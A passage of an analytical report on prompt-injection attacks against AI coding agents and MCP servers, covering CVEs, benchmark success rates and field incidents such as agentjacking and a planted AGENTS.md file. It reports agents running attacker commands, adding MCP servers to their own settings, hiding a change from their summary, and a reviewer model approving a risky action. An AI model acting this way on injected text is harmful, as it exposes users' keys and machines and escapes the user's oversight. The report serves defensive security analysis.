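Cyata writes that the flaws work on any configuration, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* repeats that they work "out of the box". This is true for reading and deleting files but not for running code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rates the `git_diff` flaw as medium, at 6.3, and The Hacker News (2026) lists the same score for the missing repository check. Both scores cover each flaw alone, so they understate the risk when a second server is present.

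Anthropic at first classed Cyata's June 2025 report as informative, meaning it needed no fix. It reopened the case after the researchers sent a second report in July that included the code execution, and accepted it in September. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the developers removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 because the server was meant to work only with existing repositories. The other fixes followed in December. Infosecurity Magazine describes only versions from before 8 December as affected, but that cutoff is too early. Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18 or later.

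The update stops an agent from creating repositories through this server, but it can't stop a separate tool from writing a filter into an existing repository's settings. The host or the Filesystem server has to prevent that. Cyata notes that some of the paths its researchers used have since become more restricted.

### Why the flaw kept coming back

Intezer's attack needed no new weakness, because version 0.1.42 had left `mcp.json` open to the agent in Kiro's default mode.

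Protecting one file at a time would have left a similar gap. If AWS had protected only `mcp.json`, Cymulate's attack through `tasks.json` would still have worked, and protecting only `tasks.json` would not have stopped Intezer's attack. A file-writing tool treats these files as ordinary text, but they are dangerous because of the other software that reads them, such as Kiro's MCP loader, VS Code's task runner or Git. Protecting them individually requires finding every such file, and the list can become incomplete whenever a product gains a feature.

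Kiro Powers bundle MCP server settings with standing instructions for the agent. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reports an attack in which a malicious project leaks data after the user opens it and sends the agent a message. According to ClawBeat's summary of that article (2026), the agent copies private information into the editor's configuration, and a feature of the editor then sends it out in a network request. Researchers demonstrated the attack on Kiro 0.7.45, and AWS fixed the flaw in 0.8.140.

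With version 1.0, AWS moved away from listing dangerous cases one by one. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* explains that users previously had to set a rule for each tool, so to keep the agent from reading a file, they had to remember every tool that could read files. A rule now covers an ability, such as writing files, whichever tool the agent uses. Without any rules, the agent can read the project's files and run read-only Git commands. Kiro asks permission for any other action, so it still asks before writing to a dangerous file that nobody has listed, unless the user has allowed writes to that location.

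Kiro keeps the new rules in the user's home folder, outside the repository, much as Rehberger had recommended for the command list, so a downloaded project can't supply its own. But the published list of protected paths doesn't include the `permissions.yaml` files that hold these rules. Kiro also has built-in restrictions that a user's rules can't override. These may cover the files, although Kiro's overview of the system doesn't list them. If they don't, a user who allows the agent to write anywhere also allows it to rewrite its own permissions.

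Rules about the agent also don't apply to programs that Kiro starts itself. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, fixed in 0.8.0, in which opening a malicious project was enough to run its code. A similar problem appeared after the new permissions were introduced. AWS's *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) reports that Kiro 1.0.0 to 1.0.212 on Windows could run a program planted in a project folder when the user opened the folder, because Kiro looked there before the system's own folders. AWS fixed this in 1.0.228.

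## August 2025 to 2026: how often the attacks succeed in tests

Since August 2025, academic groups have measured how often the attacks succeed, mostly for description poisoning. The rates vary widely with the model, the host and what each group counted as a success. The researchers who demonstrated attacks on Cursor, Copilot and Kiro gave few figures on how often they worked. Intezer, for example, needed only one or two attempts against Kiro but did not publish the number of trials.

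### Poisoned descriptions on older models

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, was the first large benchmark for description poisoning. It uses 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. For each server, language models drafted poisoned tools and ordinary user requests, and the researchers checked the drafts by hand. The total is 1,348 test cases in the paper's text, but the three types in its table add up to 1,497.

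In each test, the model received descriptions of a server's real tools and one poisoned tool, as if the user had connected both a trusted server and a malicious one, followed by the user's request. The attack succeeded if the model followed the poisoned description's instructions for using a real tool and asked to use that tool. For example, a false rule about security checks might lead the model to read an SSH key before creating a file. If the model called the poisoned tool instead, the researchers counted the attack as a failure, because they were testing whether an attacker could work through trusted tools, which attract less suspicion.

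The researchers tested 16 models. They ran four of them both with and without reasoning (working through a problem in text before answering), for a total of 20 settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest attack success rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 34.3%, and the lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b without reasoning. The average over all settings was 36.5%.

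A model could have a low attack success rate without recognising the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned description and carried out the user's request. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool, which would still have sent a request to the attacker's server. The published success rates therefore understate how often the descriptions influenced the models.

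The rates overstate the danger in another respect. Wang and colleagues recorded only which tool the model asked to call and with what arguments. They did not test a host, so no user had the chance to reject the call at an approval step.

The most successful attacks changed an argument in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. They worked in 46.7% of cases on average, compared with 26.7% for attacks in which a rule about one task made the model call an unrelated tool. The first type is the shadowing attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025. The researchers suggest that it is harder for a model to notice because the call matches the user's request.

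The paper also argues that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but its evidence for this is mixed. Reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models, by 22 to 35 percentage points, but size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rate was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. All 16 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't cover hosts running models from late 2026.

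### Letting a model revise the attack

MCPTox used fixed texts, but a real attacker can revise a text that fails. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated that revision for what they call implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent misuses a legitimate tool and never calls the poisoned one, as in shadowing. They used the 548 MCPTox cases of this type.

One language model wrote five versions of a description. The system gave each version to a second model with sample requests, to see which tool that model would call, and a third model judged whether the description looked malicious. The system scored the versions, deducted points from any that the third model had flagged, and returned the best one to the first model with comments. It repeated this for up to three rounds. The researchers then ran the final descriptions once on each of 12 model settings. The table compares the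 success rates for seven of these settings with the rates for hand-written descriptions in the same type of case.

| Model | Hand-written, MCPTox's own tests | Hand-written, January 2026 tests | Revised, January 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.2–6.8% | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 56.7–71.4% | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3–53.7% | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4–64.5% | 54.0% | 72.5% |
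| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1–77.7% | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5–59.0% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8b, no reasoning | 1.7–5.5% | 4.3% | 7.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.2% comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model in the table whose results conflict with MCPTox. Hand-written descriptions succeeded against it at least seven times as often in January 2026 as in the original tests. The two sets of results agree for the other six models, so o1-mini's 82.9% is a safer example of what revision can achieve. Revision raised the success rate by more than 30 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3 but by less than two for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

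Revision also made the descriptions harder to detect. With o1-mini as the judge, one scanner flagged 17.2% of the hand-written descriptions but only 1.0% of the revised ones. A stricter detection method flagged 77.4% and 31.4%, respectively. Tests on fixed text can therefore understate how often an attacker who keeps revising will succeed and overstate how often the attack will be detected.

### Seven hosts, four attacks

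Both of these studies tested models outside the applications people use, but Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested four poisoned tools in seven hosts in November 2025. The first tool was nearly a copy of Invariant Labs' calculator. The second was described as having priority over all other tools so that it could log their use. The third made the model produce a link that hid its real address, and the fourth called for downloading and running a script.

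| Host | Attack succeeded | Partly succeeded | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.6.45 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cline 3.34.0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Langflow 1.7 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue 1.2.10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The paper summarises these results as success rates from 0% in Claude Desktop to 100% in Cursor. The 0% excludes Claude Desktop's partial success, and four other hosts also score 0% when partial successes are excluded. The 100% in Cursor means that all four attacks succeeded. If each attack had only a 75% chance of success, four independent attempts would still all succeed about a third of the time. The fourth attack is also weak evidence, because Cursor and Cline ran the script only when "explicitly instructed", apparently by the tester.

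Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't separate the two. Cursor ran with its default selection of models, while Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each of those three, one attack partly succeeded and three were blocked, though the one that partly succeeded was not the same in all three. The researchers also attribute much of the protection to the model's refusals.

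The calculator result is more useful than the percentages because it shows that Cursor still let the tool collect a configuration file and a secret file seven months after Invariant Labs' warning. Five of the seven hosts also accepted tool descriptions without any automatic check.

### Text that the user can't see

In July 2026, Rashidi's *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* measured whether malicious text can reach the model without the user noticing, which is an earlier step in the attack. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, contains a block of "tag" characters that common programs don't display. A server can hide a description in them, much as Embrace The Red did with invisible characters in Claude Desktop.

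Rashidi tested eight ways to hide or place instructions, using a real MCP client and server. The instructions were in tool descriptions, argument schemas, tool names or error messages, or in a description that changed after approval.

- All eight delivered the attacker's text to the model's context.
- Four passed a filter that searched for suspicious wording. The filter had raised no false alarm on 25 harmless descriptions.
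- Only the tag characters both passed the filter and stayed invisible in the approval view.
- None triggered a second request for approval, even when the description had changed, because MCP doesn't require one.

Three separately developed server libraries gave the same results, which suggests that the cause lies in the protocol and not in one developer's code.

Rashidi's test shows a problem with the approval step, since even a careful user can't object to text that the dialog doesn't show. The counts are not attack success rates, however. Rashidi chose the eight techniques, so "four of eight" doesn't show how often a filter would fail in practice. The test also ended when the text reached the context, and a model might not have followed it. Models often refused when Rehberger used invisible characters against Copilot.

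### Newer models, and text that gains authority

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, tested six coding-agent hosts with models from 2026. One part of their study is close to a rerun of MCPTox. They put text in the MCPTox style in a project's introductory file, which the agent read while setting up a small to-do application. The text presented a malicious script as a required security check. They set 13 objectives, such as stealing a key, deleting a database or opening the computer to remote control, and allowed ten attempts at each.

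Even with ten attempts, this plain injection succeeded in only 9 of the 78 combinations of host and objective. Seven of those were in Gemini CLI, and none were in Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. Newer models seem to resist an obvious attack better than the models in MCPTox did. But in this test the text was in a file instead of a tool description, and the models could inspect the script and see what it did, so description poisoning might still work on them.

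The researchers then found a way around this resistance. Developers train models to give the most weight to the host's standing instructions, then to the user's messages, and the least to tool results. Sometimes a host moves text into a new context and gives it a higher priority than its source should have. He and colleagues call this instruction privilege escalation.

The main example uses subagents, additional agents that each handle part of a task in their own context. The main agent reads the attacker's file as a tool result, and the file leads it to hand one step to a subagent. The host passes that step on as a user message, so nothing marks it as coming from the attacker. In one test, Codex identified a backdoor in a server and refused to start it. When the main agent handed the same request to a subagent running the same model, the subagent started the server.

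| Host and model | Objectives reached by plain injection | Objectives reached through a subagent | Successes per attempt through a subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
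| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

The last column is the most informative, because an objective counted as reached if any of up to ten attempts succeeded. In these tests, the agents could act without review.

Three of the hosts, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, also offer automatic review, in which a second model checks each action before the host carries it out. Plain injection never got past this review, but the attack through a subagent still reached all 13 objectives on all three hosts, with success rates per attempt of 37.1%, 100% and 59.1%. In one case, the reviewer rated an action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, but the reviewer treated the main agent's message to the subagent as the user's words.

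Persistent goals and scheduled tasks had the same flaw. An agent can store text in either, and the host later sends it back to the model as if the user had written it. The researchers tested four such routes in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and attacks through each route achieved all 13 objectives. Training a model to follow its user more faithfully would not prevent this, because the model would still receive the stored text as the user's. The host has to record where the text came from.

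### What the rates imply for configuration rewriting

None of the 13 objectives changes an agent's MCP servers or permissions. Some change other software settings, such as how Git routes its traffic, which certificates the computer trusts, or which keys can be used to log in to it.

A second attack in the same study is closer to configuration rewriting. The agent ran a script that installed a malicious subagent, and the host reloaded the subagent's instructions after each restart. The installation succeeded in 46.2% of trials in Claude Code, 76.9% in Qwen Code and 84.6% in Kimi, and in every trial in Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. MITRE would class this as modifying an agent's configuration, although the new file contained instructions for a model rather than a command for the host to run.

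*From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured changes to permissions more directly. Codex CLI and Claude Code can offer to save a rule that lets similar commands run in future without approval. In 58 of 100 cases, text in a repository led the agent to propose a rule broad enough for the attacker's goal. The results ranged from 9 of 25 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 18 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents proposed no such rule when the researchers left the repository unaltered.

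The 58% is the share of cases in which the researchers' automated search found something that worked. The search kept revising each repository and testing it on a copy of the same agent, so the figure is higher than the chance that a single, unrevised text would work. It is also not the chance that such an attack changes a user's permissions, because the user still has to accept the rule. The study's later results assume that they do.

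*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16 routes by which an attacker's text can gain authority or last longer, including an agent's changes to its own configuration. The researchers demonstrated attacks on 12 hosts and counted 282 vulnerable sources of context. The count shows how widespread the weakness is, but not how often an attack would get an agent to change its configuration.

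There appears to be no public benchmark for the whole attack seen in Cursor and Kiro, from outside text to a running command. The success rate of that attack is the product of three probabilities:

1. the model makes the edit;
2. the host lets the edit reach the file, given that the model makes it;
3. the host runs the new command, given that the edit is in the file.

Benchmarks such as MCPTox estimate something like the first probability, but for other actions. The second and third depend on the host and are often near 0 or 1. In Abu's attack on Cursor, both were close to 1, so the attack succeeded whenever the model made the edit. If a host reliably blocks the edit, the attack's success rate is zero for every model. MCPTox's average of 36.5% therefore doesn't estimate the success rate on either host.

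Even the first probability doesn't carry over well from one kind of attack to another. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark for injections in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, these texts succeeded in at most 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% with reasoning and 14.0% without for texts written for descriptions. Invariant Labs had seen the reverse in April 2025, when text that worked in a description failed in a WhatsApp message until the researchers adapted it. Configuration rewriting usually starts from a tool result, so success rates for poisoned descriptions don't reliably predict how often it will succeed.

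The true rate could be higher or lower than the published ones. Coding agents edit files constantly, and MCPTox's most successful attacks were those closest to what the user had asked for, so a model might treat an edit to a settings file as routine. But developers can train newer models to treat files such as `mcp.json` with caution. Existing studies don't settle which effect is stronger, but they do show that a host shouldn't rely on the model's refusals to protect its settings. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted every plain injection in He and colleagues' tests, but all three failed when the request came through a subagent.

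### Repeated attempts

A low success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try many times. If the attack rewrites configuration, one success may be enough, because the changed settings remain in place for later sessions.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

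| Number of attempts | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | more than 99.9% |

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds 10% of the time needs seven. One agent might read many malicious issues, or many developers' agents might read the same one. In the second case, the even chance is that at least one developer is affected, not that any particular developer is.

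The formula also explains how attacks on Claude Code could succeed in 31.7% of attempts and still achieve each of the 13 objectives at least once. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

Real attempts are often not independent. VS Code runs its models at a temperature of zero, so an injected text that fails once will probably fail again for the same request, and repeating it a hundred times may add little to the chance of success.

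Differences between targets have a similar effect. Suppose an attack always works on the 10% of computers with an outdated host and never works on the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, but ten attempts against one randomly chosen computer have only a 10% chance of succeeding at all. The formula's 65.1% is the chance of at least one success when the attack is tried on ten randomly chosen computers.

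Other kinds of dependence between attempts favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise p with every attempt, as the automated revision in *MCP-ITP* did over three rounds. An early success can also make later attacks easier, for instance by adding a command to the list of commands the agent runs without asking. But a user who notices a failed attempt can end the series by disconnecting the server or blocking the person who posted the text.

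## 2025 to October 2026: what has been seen outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence that anyone is using these attacks against real users than there is of the flaws themselves, and success rates in tests don't show whether such use is happening. Some of the evidence comes from researchers who tried their attacks on companies' live systems, and the companies could easily mistake such a test for a crime.

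### Flaws without known victims

The attacks on Cursor, Copilot, Amp and Kiro were demonstrations by researchers. The CVE record for MCPoison listed no known exploitation in August 2025, the month Check Point published the flaw. Abu's account of CurXecute and Fishbein's account of the Kiro attack describe the researchers' own tests, so they don't show whether anyone else has used these attacks. A victim might also not notice an attack, because the agent's edit looks like the developer's own.

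Surveys of vulnerable servers can't fill this gap. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to help examine more than 19,000 open-source MCP server repositories. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. A survey that counts every flagged vulnerability as exploitable could therefore overstate the danger many times over. It would also miss attacks that need no flaw in a server, such as a poisoned GitHub issue that GitHub's MCP server passes on correctly.

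### postmark-mcp: one added line

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was a copy of a legitimate one. In September 2025, a developer using the name "phanpak" uploaded the package `postmark-mcp` to npm, the public library of JavaScript code. It let an agent send messages through the email service Postmark. According to Koi Security, the company that exposed it, every version up to 1.0.15 worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of each email to the developer.

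Accounts differ on what that line was. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that it "told agents" to copy in the outside address, which would make this description poisoning. The other evidence points to the server's program code. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) places the change at line 231, and The Hacker News (2025) describes a one-line alteration to a copied library. OSV's malicious-package entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also attributes the leak to the package itself. Koi's post may have caused the confusion, because it warns at length that an AI assistant will obey a tool that tells it to copy someone in.

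If the server's code added the address, the agent requested an ordinary email to the right person, and nobody had to deceive the model. A scanner that reads tool descriptions would have found nothing wrong, and an approval dialog showing the complete tool call would have looked normal. The case resembles the rug pull that Invariant Labs had warned about in April, except that the developer changed the code and not the description. Storing a fingerprint of the description therefore wouldn't have caught the change, but staying on an older version of the package would have avoided it.

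The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, and Security Boulevard reports about 1,500 a week. The two figures are compatible if the package was online for little more than a week. Neither measures the number of victims, because the total includes downloads of the clean versions and a download doesn't show that anyone sent mail through the server. The developer has deleted the package from npm, but that doesn't protect people who had already installed it.

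### Malware that edits an agent's settings directly

Users of `postmark-mcp` had added the server themselves, so it didn't have to change a configuration file. By June 2026, attackers were also using malware to plant files for coding agents on developers' machines. Tenable describes Miasma, a worm (a program that copies itself from one victim to the next) that spread through npm packages from 1 June. Its third wave, on 5 June, added files aimed at Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and VS Code to preserve the attacker's access.

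Miasma was a real attack in which malware that was already running wrote the files itself. It therefore differs from the configuration rewriting seen in Cursor and Kiro, and training a model to refuse injected instructions would have made no difference at that stage. If the planted files count as configuration, Miasma still appears to be a real-world use of MITRE's broader technique, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, which would justify a higher grade than "Demonstrated".

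A smaller npm package worked in a similar way. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5587* (2026), installing `0x2ai-demo1` copied an `.mcp.json`, a `CLAUDE.md` and a Claude Code settings file into the developer's project. The `.mcp.json` listed a new MCP server called `chatroom` that connected to an address belonging to the package's author, and the `CLAUDE.md` gave the agent new standing instructions. OSV lists the package as malicious, but its name suggests that somebody built it to demonstrate a product, perhaps without criminal intent.

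### Agentjacking: fake error reports at real companies

On 9 June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, which describes an attack it calls agentjacking. The attack starts with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report.

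Tenet's false report has a "Resolution" section, formatted like Sentry's own advice, that contains a command to download and run an npm package. When a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors, Sentry's MCP server returns the report, and the agent runs the command in the terminal with the developer's permissions.

This attack crosses the first two boundaries, from outside text to context and from context to tool call. The agent doesn't change any settings itself, and its role ends with that call. But a program running with the developer's permissions could then edit the agent's configuration.

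Tenet reports 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those to which an outsider could send false errors. For an attack to work, someone at the organisation must also use an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a success rate of 85% across agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attacks.

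The 85% figure can't be applied to the 2,388 organisations. Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on its reports, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* places those agents at more than 100 organisations. If Tenet sent a report to all 2,388, agents ran its package at a little over 4% of them, and the share was higher if it sent reports to fewer.

These were real machines, but the sender was a security company. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reported that it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique.

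The software company Nutrient did report a criminal attack of this kind. On 3 June, it began receiving strange alerts through Sentry. Nutrient's *Emerging threats* describes a message written like a maintenance guide, with tags that read like permissions for an AI agent. One tag named a terminal command that the agent was supposedly allowed to run. An engineer asked a coding agent to investigate. The agent noticed that the package involved had a name imitating one of Sentry's, and advised against running it. Nutrient's security staff analysed the package and found that it would have sent out every environment variable on the machine, including any access keys.

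Nutrient treated the sender as an attacker, but the package closely matches HEAL Security's description, in *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, of the one Tenet used in its tests.

| | Tenet's test | Alert at Nutrient |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | False Sentry error with a "Resolution" section | False Sentry error with a "Resolution" section |
| Label on outgoing data | "ResponsibleDisclosure [SECURITY SCAN]" | The same words, in a field bearing Tenet's name |
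| Configuration files | Checks the sizes of files for AWS and Docker, among others | Checks the presence and sizes of the same files, among others |
| Environment variables | Checks them and returns limited data | Sends all of them |
| Date | Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June | Alerts began on 3 June |

Nutrient more likely received Tenet's test than an imitation of it, because the alerts arrived six days before Tenet published anything, and an impostor would have needed to know the wording of an unpublished test. Nutrient itself regards the label as a disguise, and OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), the record of a sister package that sent data to the same address, also describes it as one. The main reason for doubt is the row on environment variables, because HEAL Security describes a more restrained package than the one Nutrient analysed. In any case, the incident is weak evidence that criminals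 had adopted agentjacking by June.

Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem. It called the attack "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, and added a filter for one string from Tenet's test. Nutrient, which was itself targeted, gives a reason to accept part of that answer. Sentry has to take reports from browsers it doesn't control, and if a website gave its visitors a secret for signing those reports, an attacker could copy it.

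Another field test needed no deception. Many websites publish a file called `llms.txt`, which describes the site for language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers collected 8,265 such files and found 120 that pointed to packages or web domains nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only reported back. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed. The data showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, had started the installations.

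This shows that agents inside large companies install software based on a web page's contents, and that an attacker could have registered the same names first. It wasn't prompt injection, because the websites' owners had written those files in good faith.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported the clearest known case of an attacker trying to get a user's agent to rewrite its own tool settings. It published its findings on 22 October 2026 as *Markdown Is the New Executable*, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

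Forever's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing `function-color`, an npm package from a malicious campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Blocking a known malicious package is routine, but the researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, looked further because the instruction to install it had come from an `AGENTS.md` file of standing instructions in the Downloads folder, where the customer had been running the agent.

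Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes a 13 KB document written for Codex and disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. Its length seems deliberate, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package.

Weizman and Samet then reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine. They opened Codex in the folder with the planted file and gave it a task. Before starting the task, Codex added an MCP server called "project tools" to `~/.codex/config.toml`, its settings file for the whole machine, and then installed the package. From then on, every Codex session loaded the attacker's server, whichever project the user opened. Deleting the `AGENTS.md` would not have removed the server.

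Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. In most attempts, the researchers used a harmless program that opened the calculator in place of the malicious package, and they ran the malicious package only once. Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts, so the rate is hard to compare with rates from larger studies.

The sequence is nearly the same as in CurXecute and in Intezer's attack on Kiro, but this time researchers found the text on a customer's computer rather than writing it themselves. It is less certain whether that customer's settings changed. Forever reports a blocked installation on that computer, and saw the new server in its own reproduction, where Codex changed its settings before installing anything. If the customer's agent worked in the same order, the attacker's server may already have been in the configuration file when Forever blocked the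 installation.

### How the file got there

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers assume that a browser saved it from a website. To show that this is possible, they built a test page that put a file in the Downloads folder as soon as the visitor left. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet* adds that whether this works depends on the browser and its settings. Operating systems ask the user before they run a downloaded program, but they don't ask about a text file.

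Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder the user has trusted, and the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. The user made that decision before the file existed, which is the problem Mindgard had raised about repositories. The problem is worse here because any website the user visits may be able to add files to the Downloads folder, whereas changing a repository normally requires some access to it.

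It is also unknown who wrote the file and how many other people received it. Forever's customer figures show only how many could be at risk. About half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Claude Code was started there more than 1,300 times. About a quarter of agent sessions open a web browser, so an agent could visit the malicious page and fetch the file itself, with nobody watching.

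### A different attack on Claude Code

The researchers also tested whether Claude Code had the same weakness, in a demonstration using their own `CLAUDE.md`, inspired by the attacker's file. Claude Code was much harder to mislead, and the version of the file that worked installed no malware. It presented a small settings change as the address of a company's internal gateway. The change made Claude Code send its requests for the model to the researchers' server.

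Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers could replay to take over the account. When Claude Code next started in that folder, their server could also send it fake model responses containing commands to run. Check Point had abused the same address setting through a repository in 2025, but Anthropic's fix for that attack doesn't help if the agent writes the setting after the user has trusted the folder.

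Claude Code followed through about 50% of the time, but accounts differ on what this figure measures. Mynavi News applies it to running remote code, while Help Net Security and Playtech connect it with the settings change that exposes the token. The second reading fits better with another result. By having Claude Code start a helper agent, the researchers got code to run within the same session in only about a fifth of tests. Claude Code also normally asks the user to approve such a settings change, and the 50% figure doesn't measure how many users would agree.

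One rate measures how often Codex followed instructions in an attacker's file to run a program, and the other measures how often Claude Code acted on a different file written for a different purpose, so the two rates shouldn't be used to rank the products.

### Is there anything to patch?

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent works as intended when it follows the instruction file in its folder, just as a browser does when it displays a fraudulent page.

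OpenAI had taken a similar view of an earlier demonstration, described in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. A malicious code library wrote an `AGENTS.md` that led Codex to add a five-minute delay to a program and omit it from the summary of its changes. OpenAI concluded that this added little to the existing risk from a compromised library. That is reasonable when the attacker's code is already running on the machine, but it doesn't apply to Forever's case, where a website can only save a text file and can't run a program until an agent obeys the text.

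The researchers' argument is convincing about Codex reading the file, since an agent that ignored `AGENTS.md` would be less useful to every honest project. It is less convincing about what Codex did next, because setting up a project seldom requires adding a server to the settings for the whole machine. A host can also require the user's approval before such a write, as Kiro now does for `mcp.json`. How much protection Codex's sandbox gives depends on how the user has configured it. The researchers advise users to keep sandboxes and approval prompts switched on and to check their settings files for servers they didn't add. Both companies could strengthen those protections without changing how their agents read instructions.

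## 2025 to 2026: treating what tools return as untrusted

The usual security advice for these attacks is to treat whatever a tool returns as untrusted. Because the agent has to read the text to do its job, the host has to limit what the text can make the agent do. Developers can train the model to give tool results less authority, scan for attacks, or design the host so that tool results can't determine which actions the agent takes.

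The MCP specification leaves most of the handling of untrusted text to the host. Its checks on tool results don't catch a politely worded instruction in an issue comment. It advises distrusting tool descriptions from untrusted servers, but the host must still decide what the model may do after reading those descriptions or tool results.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix the bug in issue 12 of a public repository. A stranger has commented that the project now needs an MCP server called `test-runner` and that whoever fixes the bug should add it to `mcp.json` with the command `echo hello`. Each defence treats this comment differently.

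### Marking tool results and training the model

The weakest form of the rule leaves the model to decide whether to follow instructions in a tool result. The host labels the comment as a tool result and can also make its origin more conspicuous. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Spotlighting marks or encodes the untrusted text, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after it. Developers also train the model to follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks tool results last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that generates malicious instructions for the model to resist.

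AI laboratories publish results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. The table combines OpenAI's figures with figures for Anthropic's models from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Digital Applied (2026) and VentureBeat.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI's own indirect injections | 0.21% per attempt |
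| GPT-6 Astra | September | 1,810 attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
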